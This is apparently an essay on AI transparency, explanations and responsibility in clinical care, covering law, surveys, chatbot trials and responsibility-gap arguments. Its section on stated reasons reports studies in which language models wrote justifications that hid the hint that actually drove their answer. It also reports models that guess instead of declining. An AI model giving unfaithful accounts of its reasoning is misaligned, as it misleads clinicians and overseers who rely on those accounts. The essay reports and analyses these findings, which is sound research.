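| How reliable it is for cases like this one | Yes, to know how much weight to give it | Yes, because it affects how certain his risks are | Yes, from tests on its own patients |
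| How it works in general | Which data it uses and how it weighs harms | How it weighs harms | Enough to check what an update changes |
| Why it gave this output | When she doubts it or has to explain it | In terms he can dispute | When it investigates an error |

An overall figure for reliability can mislead. Suppose the hospital tests the ward system on 1,000 patients. It gives the right recommendation for 92 per cent of the 950 who weigh at least 50 kilograms, but for only half of the 50 who weigh less. Its overall score is about 90 per cent (899 ÷ 1,000), which is a poor guide to its reliability for a patient of 45 kilograms. A physician who treats one such patient a month will take years to notice the difference, but the hospital can find it in an afternoon because it has everyone's results.

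The physician needs to know that the program uses only the hospital's records, though she doesn't need to know how engineers train a neural network. If she is unaware of this limit, she has no particular reason to ask the patient about bleeds elsewhere, and she may never hear about the one he had after a tooth extraction abroad. Both she and the patient need to know that the developer counted a clot as worse than a bleed, because the patient may disagree.

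### How an output arose and why it holds

A system is opaque if its users, or even its makers, cannot tell how or why it gave an output. Braun and colleagues distinguish how an output arose, meaning which calculations, rules or parameters produced it, from why it holds, meaning what causal relationship connects the patient's data with the result. A system that has only learned correlations may not reveal any such relationship.

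Users can read every rule a program follows and still not know why a rule holds. In 2015 the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described a program that had learned to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of its rules was that asthma lowered the risk. Anyone could read the rule, but it did not include the reason for this pattern in the data, which was that hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that followed the rule and sent such patients home would have put them in great danger.

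It is also difficult to know how a neural network reaches a recommendation. Developers can usually state the network's general principles, but Braun and colleagues point out that the grounds for a particular recommendation tend to be opaque to both designers and users. A hospital can therefore honestly say that it knows how its system works and still be unable to tell a patient why the system recommended a drug for him.

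Braun and colleagues also distinguish transparency about inputs from transparency about outputs. Transparency about inputs helps people who are deciding whether to give a system certain data and want to know what it will do with the data. A patient might agree to let the program read his blood results but not his psychiatric notes. Transparency about outputs helps people who already have a result and want to know how the system reached it. In the integrative version of the ward case, the system collects the data itself, so it may do so before anyone has asked how the data will be used.

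### Whether approving an opaque output makes someone an instrument

Köhler held that people use AI systems as instruments. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that it can be the other way round:

1. A person exercises her agency only if she knows the reasons for what she does and adopts them as her own.
2. Someone who approves an opaque recommendation does not know the reasons that support it. The only reason she can give is that the AI said so.
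3. She is therefore not exercising her agency, and acts as an instrument of the system.

One example is a bank employee who decides on loans. If she approves a loan because the applicant earns enough to repay it, and her principle is to lend only to people who can repay, the decision is hers. If she approves it because an opaque program recommended it, her decision is in effect arbitrary. An explanation would let her compare the program's reasons with her principles and accept or reject those reasons.

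The same reasoning would make most physicians instruments, with or without AI. Few of them could explain how a laboratory analyser measures potassium, yet they treat patients based on its results. The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good reason to prescribe these drugs because there was evidence that they helped.

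This suggests that known reliability can stand in for reasons. A physician who knows that the AI has been right for 92 out of 100 patients like this one has a much better reason to start an anticoagulant than "the AI said so", and she can adopt it as her own. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a similar view in 2021, arguing that a reliable process justifies belief in its results even if nobody can see how it works. They added that this is not enough to justify acting on those results.

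They were right to add this. A potassium result is a factual finding, but the ward system's recommendation also contains a value judgement, which no record of past success can confirm. Reliability can replace reasons for the system's estimates of the two risks, but not for how it weighs them against each other.

Physicians also know when to distrust a laboratory result. If red blood cells burst in the sample tube, they release potassium, and the potassium reading comes out too high. A physician who has learned this will repeat a test that gives a surprising result, even if she couldn't describe the analyser's electronics. Knowing that a system is reliable is a good substitute for knowing its reasons only if the user also knows when the system fails. If she knows neither the reasons for a recommendation nor how reliable it is, Brand and Nannini's argument succeeds, because she has nothing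 to go on except the recommendation itself.

Their argument also concerns the person affected by the decision. Following the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, they hold that moral duties bind people who could in principle change places and who share their reasons with each other. The bank employee could one day be the applicant, but a program could not, so if she can't give the applicant any reasons, he has nobody to exchange reasons with. Statistics about reliability don't fully meet this concern, because they show that the advice is usually good but give him nothing about his own case to dispute.

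But the employee can still have her own reasons. On the ward, the physician can tell the patient what the risks are, how she weighs them and how she has taken his fear of bleeding into account, even if she cannot reconstruct the system's calculation. She owes him reasons for the decision rather than an account of the software. An explanation of the software may even mislead them both. Brand and Nannini acknowledge that explanations help only if they are truthful, and that researchers still dispute how well after-the-fact explanations of an opaque model represent what it did.

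### Presumed knowledge as a norm

"We presume that the physician knows this" can be a prediction or a norm. As a prediction, it is false if most physicians lack the knowledge. As a norm, it means that we may hold her to what she ought to have known, even if she didn't. A driver can't escape a fine by saying he missed the sign, and a physician who prescribes an anticoagulant can't excuse herself by saying she never learned that it causes bleeding. A survey showing widespread ignorance would not refute the norm, but it might show that the norm is too demanding.

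The norm's counterpart in philosophy is the epistemic condition on moral responsibility. In the usual version of this condition, a person is to blame for a harm only if she knew what she was doing and what might come of it, or if her ignorance was her own fault. Philosophers disagree about when ignorance is someone's fault. Suppose the system's instructions include a warning that nobody has tested it on patients under 50 kilograms. The physician hasn't read them, starts the drug for a 45-kilogram patient on the system's advice, and the patient bleeds.

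Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen have argued that a person is to blame for her ignorance only if it results from something she did while knowing it was wrong, such as skipping a training session she knew she had to attend. If she sincerely thought the session was optional, they would look for an earlier fault behind that belief, and would often find none. Their view excuses much carelessness. William FitzPatrick replied in 2008 that people are also to blame if they could reasonably have been expected to find out, given their abilities and opportunities.

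FitzPatrick's standard is better suited to professionals, because patients depend on them to find things out. It also helps identify unfair presumptions. The physician had no reasonable opportunity to learn about the untested patients if the developer left them out of the instructions, or if an update changed the system overnight and nobody told her. It would also be unfair to presume she knows why a neural network recommended "start" when its own makers can't tell. A hospital doesn't solve these problems by making her tick a box to confirm she has read a 90-page manual. The tick shows that the hospital made the manual available, but with 96 seconds for each patient, she won't look anything up in it.

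Presuming knowledge is harder to justify for a patient, because he is ill, has no professional duty to study the system and probably did not choose it. His consent authorises a treatment only if he understands what he is agreeing to. A signed consent form is some evidence that he received the information, but weak evidence that he understood it.

Physicians can't tell patients everything, so courts have had to decide which information matters. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor should realise that this particular patient would. The case was about childbirth, but its test is also useful for AI-assisted decisions. Most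 patients would not care which programming language the developer used, but a patient who dreads a bleed would care that the recommendation is based on ranking a bleed as the lesser harm.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The law can make it fairer to presume that people know something by requiring someone to tell them. Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR require organisations that make decisions by purely automated means to tell people so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the likely consequences. The CJEU explained what counts as meaningful information in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

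An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency later told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. But the information it sent her, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

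An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU, by contrast, held that the organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", however complex the system, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The court reasoned that people cannot properly use their right to contest these decisions unless they understand the reasons for them. In its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court adds that it could be appropriate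 to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

The ward case shows what such an explanation might look like. With the harms and risks given earlier, withholding the drug has an expected harm of 0.48. If *p* is the patient's risk of a bleed on the drug, starting it has an expected harm of 0.1 + 8*p*, which exceeds 0.48 once *p* is above 4.75 per cent. The physician could tell him: "The system put your risk of a bleed at 3 per cent. If it had been 5 per cent, it would have recommended against the drug." A patient who remembers a serious bleed that is missing from his records would then know that the omission could change the recommendation. He still does not learn why his data predict a 3 per cent risk, so the explanation removes only part of the opacity.

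Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

The ruling covers only decisions that count as automated. Since the SCHUFA judgment, these include some scores that a person formally acts on. But if the physician actually decides for herself, the patient cannot use the ruling to demand to know the system's logic.

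### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains information duties of its own, which apply to the "providers" that develop AI systems and the "deployers" that use them. The EU weakened one of these duties and postponed others in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

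| Article | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| 13 | Providers supply instructions for using high-risk systems | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| 50 | Providers let people know when they are dealing with an AI system | In force since August 2026 |
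| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | Unclear |

Before the amendment, Article 4 required organisations to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The amended article requires organisations to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they need not "guarantee any specific level" of it in anyone. The EU said it made the change because the old duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller firms. Under the new text, a hospital can comply fully while a particular physician understands very little, so its compliance is weak evidence of what she knows.

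Article 13 requires instructions specific to each high-risk system. They must cover its purpose, its accuracy, the circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. The physician would learn from them whether anyone had tested the program on patients under 50 kilograms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amended law, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law, which can include medical devices.

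Many hospitals may have to wait even after the starting date, because systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can also limit Article 13 where other product laws already protect people equally well.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses that such duties cover products that interact with users, whether or not they are high-risk. If the patient from the ward asks a chatbot about his medication, he must be able to tell that it is a chatbot. The provider need not tell him if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception is a legal presumption of knowledge. Article 50 would not have helped him on the ward, because he never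 interacted with the recommender there.

Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only to systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness or filter job applications. An ordinary treatment recommender is not listed, so the patient on the ward would have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

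It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. Austria's Sozialministerium, in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), expected it to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus postponed most of Chapter III, but the European Commission's *Article 86* places the right in Chapter IX, which suggests that it started on time. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in the postponed part of Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that there are no high-risk systems for the right to cover until December 2027.

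Article 86 adds somewhat more to the GDPR than an analysis by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests. The analysis finds that it adds little now that the CJEU reads Article 22 so broadly, but Article 86 covers decisions based on a system's output even if a person has carefully weighed that output. A job applicant whose recruiter read the software's score and then thought hard about it could get an explanation under Article 86, but perhaps not under the GDPR. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that without an explanation people can't challenge decisions that are unfair or wrong.

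### The US rule on independent review

US law gives developers an incentive to inform physicians. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software is not a medical device, and so escapes oversight by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
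3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It is meant to let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

The FDA set out its current reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), legally non-binding guidance issued that January. It recommends that developers meet the independent-review criterion by describing the intended patients, the data the software needs, how they developed it and how well it performed in studies. The output should also alert the physician to anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. The FDA thinks it helps if she can see how the software's logic applied to her patient, which would be difficult to show for many neural networks.

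The ward system would probably have to change to qualify. The FDA considers software to fail the third criterion if it gives a specific treatment output instead of options, though the agency does not intend to enforce its rules when only one option is clinically appropriate. An output of "start" alone would therefore be a problem for a patient who could reasonably take the anticoagulant or go without it. A ranked list of both options, with the reasons for each, would be safer for the developer and more useful to the physician.

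Software for urgent decisions also fails, because a physician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still has not explained when a decision is "time-critical". The stroke alerts described earlier would fail anyway, since they analyse images. Software that gives recommendations to patients also counts as a device, because the exemption covers only tools for professionals.

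Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective. Under the law, known reliability can thus substitute for reasons, roughly as Durán and Jongsma proposed. Either the physician can check the basis for a recommendation herself, or a regulator can check the product. This division of labour is sensible because the physician can judge reasons well but is poorly placed to test reliability.

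The exemption's weakness is that it depends on how the developer intends people to use the software. The FDA's examples describe clinicians whom the developer expects to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the basis for a recommendation. A hospital could buy an exempt program and ask one physician to approve 300 of its recommendations a day. The program would probably remain exempt, even though the physician would not have time for the review that justified exempting it.

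## What users in fact know

The FDA's exemption for decision support software assumes that clinicians have enough training to review a recommendation, and consent to treatment assumes that patients understand what they are agreeing to. Researchers have begun to check such assumptions by surveying clinicians, interviewing patients and watching laypeople use chatbots.

### What clinicians report

In early 2025, Darla, Miltz and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians in the intensive care units and emergency departments of Emory Healthcare, a hospital network in Atlanta. They report in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) that 79 per cent agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, but only 47 per cent agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights. They interpret the gap as a sign that clinicians' trust depends on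 transparency.

That is a lot to infer from 57 volunteers in one network. The questions were also about AI in general, whereas reliability is a property of a particular system. Of the 57, 35 had never used AI in their clinical work. Neither figure measures what users know. Understanding a system should sometimes reduce trust in it, as it would for a physician who learned why the pneumonia program rated asthma patients as low-risk.

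Three-quarters of the clinicians would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient, but only 44 per cent would for a critically ill one. Being more cautious with sicker patients is a sensible way to limit the harm a system can do, but clinicians also need to know where it fails. The ward system was wrong about half of the patients under 50 kilograms, many of whom could be stable.

Of the 22 clinicians who had used AI at work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier. A nurse practitioner said that new tools get "rolled out without much explanation or any explanation at all". Most of the 11 interviewees preferred to learn from a specially trained colleague on the unit and did not want another online course.

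*Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* (Mihut, Pantea and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 287 people in Romania, including dental professionals, lawyers, forensic physicians and healthcare administrators. Only 25 per cent had attended a course or conference on AI, and 33 per cent were aware of the EU AI Act. Between 84 and 91 per cent endorsed each of several safeguards, including refusing to trust systems whose outputs cannot be verified, but few respondents had received any instruction that might help them check a system.

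The Romanian survey ended in April 2026, three months before the EU weakened Article 4, so the stricter duty to ensure AI literacy was in force throughout. The survey can't show how many employers breached that duty, because the respondents were not a random sample and some may not have used AI at work. But its results are a reason not to assume that people are trained just because the law requires it.

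Some clinicians may not want to know that a recommendation comes from AI. When Darla and colleagues showed their interviewees two versions of a mock alert, 8 of the 11 preferred the one that did not mention AI, and some said they were tired of the term. The versions differed in several ways, so the mention of AI may not explain the preference. A hospital that left it out would make its alerts less irritating, but its physicians might then be unable to tell patients that AI was involved.

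### Keeping track of an agent

Once a physician has learned everything on the previous section's list about a recommender, such as its purpose and reliability, she is ready to use it. She needs to know more about an AI agent, because it acts between her visits. Suppose the agent on the ward is allowed to adjust doses as well as order tests. At 3 a.m. a poor kidney result arrives, so the agent halves the anticoagulant dose and orders another test for noon. If that result is normal, it will restore the full dose.

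The physician who comes on duty at eight needs to know what the agent has done, or she may halve a dose it has already halved. She also needs to know what it will do next, or she may promise the patient a low dose that the agent raises after lunch. A log of past actions would prevent only the first mistake. Each new result can also change the agent's plan, so her knowledge goes out of date in a way that knowledge of a recommender does not.

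Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany about systems like this for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees expected relief from routine administration and better coordination of care, but also new work in monitoring the system, verifying its output and handling exceptions it could not deal with. These were largely predictions, and they do not show how well a busy physician can keep track of an agent. A hospital could test that by stopping her at random moments and asking what the agent is about to do.

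### What patients know and want to know

For *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 members of the councils that advise a New Jersey hospital network on behalf of patients and families. Disclosure came up most often. The researchers describe it as an ethical "floor", because participants thought that patients who did not know about the AI could have no say in its use.

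A questionnaire asked participants to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Participants agreed more strongly that all patients should be told how AI is used in their care (an average of 4.48) than that patients should be able to opt out (3.33). They agreed least with giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions (1.38).

The respondents' self-rated understanding was modest, averaging 3.00 for how AI models work and 2.71 for how developers build them. Patients in general probably know less, since these respondents had volunteered to advise hospitals and 17 of the 21 had at least a bachelor's degree.

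Participants expected clinicians to interpret the system's output and explain its role. Clinicians can do this only if they understand the system, and more than half of the AI users in the Atlanta survey complained of too little training. A patient may rely on the physician to understand the system, while the physician relies on the hospital to have tested it, and neither the physician nor the hospital may have the knowledge that others assume they have.

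Stein and colleagues also conclude that a physician who overrules the system need not tell the patient, since patients have already entrusted her with the final judgement. This conclusion is too strong for the patient on the ward. If the system recommended withholding the drug because of a high risk of bleeding, and the physician started it anyway, a patient who dreads a bleed would want to know about the disagreement.

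Surveys can't easily show how often patients know that a hospital has used AI on them, because patients who don't know can't report it. Surveys work better for AI that people choose to use themselves. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, a US health research organisation, in which 32 per cent of adults said they had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. A similar question about treatment recommenders would count only the patients who had been told that one was used. To find the others, a hospital would have to compare patients' answers with its records of which systems it had run.

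### Laypeople and chatbots: the Oxford-led trial

In the same poll, 41 per cent of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well chatbots, which are built on large language models (LLMs), help with this decision.

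Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home, and revised them until they agreed on the best of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three models or any other source they liked. Most people in the last group used a search engine or a trusted website. Participants had to choose one of the five responses and name the conditions they had considered. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

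When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 per cent of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2 per cent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

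Some of the loss happened before the models gave any advice, as the rates at which they named a relevant condition show:

| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants often left out facts that the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. A doctor would have asked about these symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

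The rest of the loss came when participants chose which suggestions to keep. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34 per cent of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random.

The advice could also depend on small differences in wording. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages to the model. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second participant could not have known that a slightly different message would have produced the right advice.

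The participants were not ill, and real fear might have made them more careful or less. The comparison with the models alone also somewhat favours the models, because they received a tidy written account of each case, though developers often test them this way. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after someone has turned a patient's worries into a well-formed question, and so skip the stage where many real consultations fail.

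### Whether newer models close the gap

Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced the ones they used. But better models do not always help people more. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment on finding live events, researchers randomly assigned users a model from April 2025 or one of two much newer ones, and the newer models did not improve users' searches.

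In other settings, people have gained a great deal from using AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to leading models outperformed novices without it on seven of eight sets of biology tasks. Those with access also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert results. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

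Medical students also gained in the trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, where 34 students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for 34 students without one. The students had typically completed about four years of study, so they probably knew which findings to mention and which of the model's suggestions fitted those findings. Many participants in the Oxford-led trial lacked this knowledge.

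A chatbot can supply some of this knowledge by asking questions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that asks for relevant details before it answers. In a blinded comparison, people found it more helpful and better suited to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot. Interview participants were willing to wait several turns for an answer.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots built on the same model. One followed a structured procedure to prepare people for a doctor's appointment, and the other had only minimal instructions. In the study of 802 US adults, users rated the structured chatbot higher, and so did clinicians who did not know which chatbot they were assessing. Since the model was the same, the procedure must have made the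 difference. Google's researchers ran both projects, and neither tested whether people chose the right care, the decision that went wrong in the Oxford-led trial.

A user may also not know which of his remarks will change the advice. He may, for example, add "my wife thinks it's nothing" only as background. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of OpenAI's health service on 60 written cases. In more than half of the emergencies, the service advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to hospital at once. In borderline cases, its advice was also much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if the case included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms.

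### Whether explanations expose wrong advice

Experiments give little reason to expect that explanations will usually help users reject wrong advice. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with help from an AI model. Without the model, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. It still fell by 9.1 points when the predictions came with images highlighting what the model had relied on, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

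Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The tasks included judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. People with explanations did no better overall than people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level.

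However, in 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard answer much easier to check. Tracing a highlighted path through a maze takes a few seconds, much less time than finding one. The ward system could similarly show the date of the kidney test behind its estimate, so that the physician can immediately see that a test from last month is too old. A list of the 20 factors that most affected the estimate would be harder to check than the estimate itself.

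### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Language models add a further difficulty because they can write a fluent justification for almost any answer, whether or not it reflects what produced the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, and looked at cases in which the hint had changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Someone reading the reasoning would usually have seen an argument for the answer without learning that a hint had prompted it.

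*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) removed steps from models' written medical reasoning to see whether their answers got worse. Accuracy fell only from 92 to 90 per cent for ChatGPT 5, but from 86 to 78 per cent for Claude 4.1 Opus. If a model gets the same answer without a step, the step was probably not essential. However, the model may have used the step when it was there and found another route when it was not. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than a failure to mention a hint the model used.

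The same researchers asked ten laypeople and five physicians to rate answers to patients' questions. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. With so few raters, this is only weak evidence that a patient who prefers the clearest answer may not be choosing the best one.

A physician can still check the claims in an unfaithful explanation. If the agent lowers a dose and writes that the patient's kidneys are failing, she can look at the test result, even if something else led the agent to lower the dose. But she cannot use the explanation to predict what the agent will do with the next patient, because it does not describe what drives the agent's decisions.

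### Guessing, and what users of an unnamed model can know

Users would need to know less about a system if it reliably declined to answer questions it would otherwise get wrong. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly.

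The rate differs widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis put it at 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first guesses wrongly 59 per cent of the time and otherwise declines to answer. It gives about 24 wrong answers, so more than a quarter of its 84 answers are wrong. The second guesses wrongly 4 per cent of the time, so about 2 of its 62 answers are wrong, or roughly one in 31. A definite answer from the second model is far better evidence, although both answer the same number of questions correctly. In practice, models also differ in how many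 questions they answer correctly, and a test of facts does not show how often they guess about a patient's symptoms.

Users can't allow for this without knowing which model they are using. One participant in the Oxford-led trial justified a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", but the researchers had not told participants which model they had. Many people outside the laboratory don't know either, since a clinic's or an insurer's chatbot need not name its model. Even knowing the name may not help a user find the relevant rates. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) identifies Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the free models that laypeople are most likely to use for self-diagnosis, and neither is among the four models above. The published rates also apply to particular settings for how much effort a model spends on an answer, and a user may not see those settings.

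We can fairly presume that someone using an unnamed chatbot knows it can be wrong and, if it says so, that it is a machine, but not that they know how often it guesses, which symptoms it needs to be told about or whether its stated reasons are the real ones. They could learn a little by experimenting. One participant in the Oxford-led trial seems to have deliberately withheld a detail and used it later to check the model's suggestions. This is ingenious but risky for someone who is actually ill, because the missing detail may be the one that would have prompted advice to go to hospital. The company that runs the chatbot knows which model it uses and can measure, without putting any patient at risk, how often that model guesses.

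## Who is responsible, and what counts as human control

A company that can measure how often its chatbot guesses, but doesn't tell users, bears some responsibility if a user acts on a guess and comes to harm. Responsibility is harder to assign when more people take part in a decision. We can list the agents involved to see who might be responsible. What the machine contributed affects how much control each of them had, and what they knew, or should have known, affects whether we can fairly blame them.

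Suppose the patient on the ward weighs 45 kilograms. The system estimates his risk of a bleed at 3 per cent and recommends the anticoagulant, the physician orders it, and the patient bleeds badly. If the estimate was right, perhaps nobody did anything wrong, because 3 in 100 such patients bleed on the drug. But if the system greatly underestimates the risk for patients under 50 kilograms, he can reasonably ask who should have prevented this.

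He may be asking for several different things. *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. Roughly, culpability is being to blame, moral accountability is owing an explanation to the people affected, public accountability is owing one to the public, and active responsibility is having a duty to prevent harm. The physician may be blameless for the bleed and still owe the patient an explanation.

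### The argument for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a case in which blame seems called for but no one is fit to bear it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the term for machines that learn, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Together, their argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had enough control over what caused it and enough knowledge of what might happen.
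2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack one or the other, because the makers cannot predict what it will do and the users cannot properly supervise it.
3. The machine itself cannot bear the blame.
4. So when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

Matthias starts from the way we usually divide responsibility for machines. The operator learns from a manual what the machine will do, which gives her control over it and makes her responsible for what happens in normal use. The manufacturer is responsible for defects. A machine that keeps learning upsets this division because no manual can list everything it will do.

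One of his examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from images of cells, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. False alarms do real harm to healthy people, but they are less dangerous than missed cancers. Hospitals could ask a pathologist to check every result, but then they would not need the program.

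Sparrow imagines a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers did not choose this, and the officer who sent it could not control what it did. In a summary quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017), Sparrow says we could insist on blaming the officer, but we would then sometimes blame officers for actions they could not control. He concludes that using such weapons would be wrong, since someone must be responsible for deaths in war. Matthias thought that society could not do without learning machines and would have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

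### Whether the premises hold

The first premise is too strong if it covers every kind of responsibility. Pet owners often have to pay for damage their animals do, even if they had no direct control over them and could not have foreseen the harm. The philosopher Daniel Tigard uses this example, discussed in *Diffused responsibility* (Bleher and Braun, 2022), to deny that technology creates a special responsibility gap. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens) suggests that someone of high enough standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a military robot does. A hospital's medical director could do the same for the system on the ward.

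A defender of the premise can reply that these arrangements settle who pays or answers for a harm, not who is to blame. If a dog that has always been gentle bites a visitor, the owner may owe the visitor money, but we don't usually think she behaved badly. This reply saves the premise as a claim about blame but weakens the conclusion, because the patient could still receive compensation and an explanation even if nobody deserves blame for the bleed.

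The second premise is flawed because a developer who cannot predict what the program will recommend for a particular patient may still know how often it is wrong and for whom. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they do not guarantee that the machine won't make mistakes. Surgeons cannot give that guarantee either, but we hold them responsible if they operate when the risk is too high. Many clinical programs also stop learning before they reach a hospital, so the hospital can test the version it will use. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow in a similar way, by looking for responsibility in the whole military chain of command instead of in one officer.

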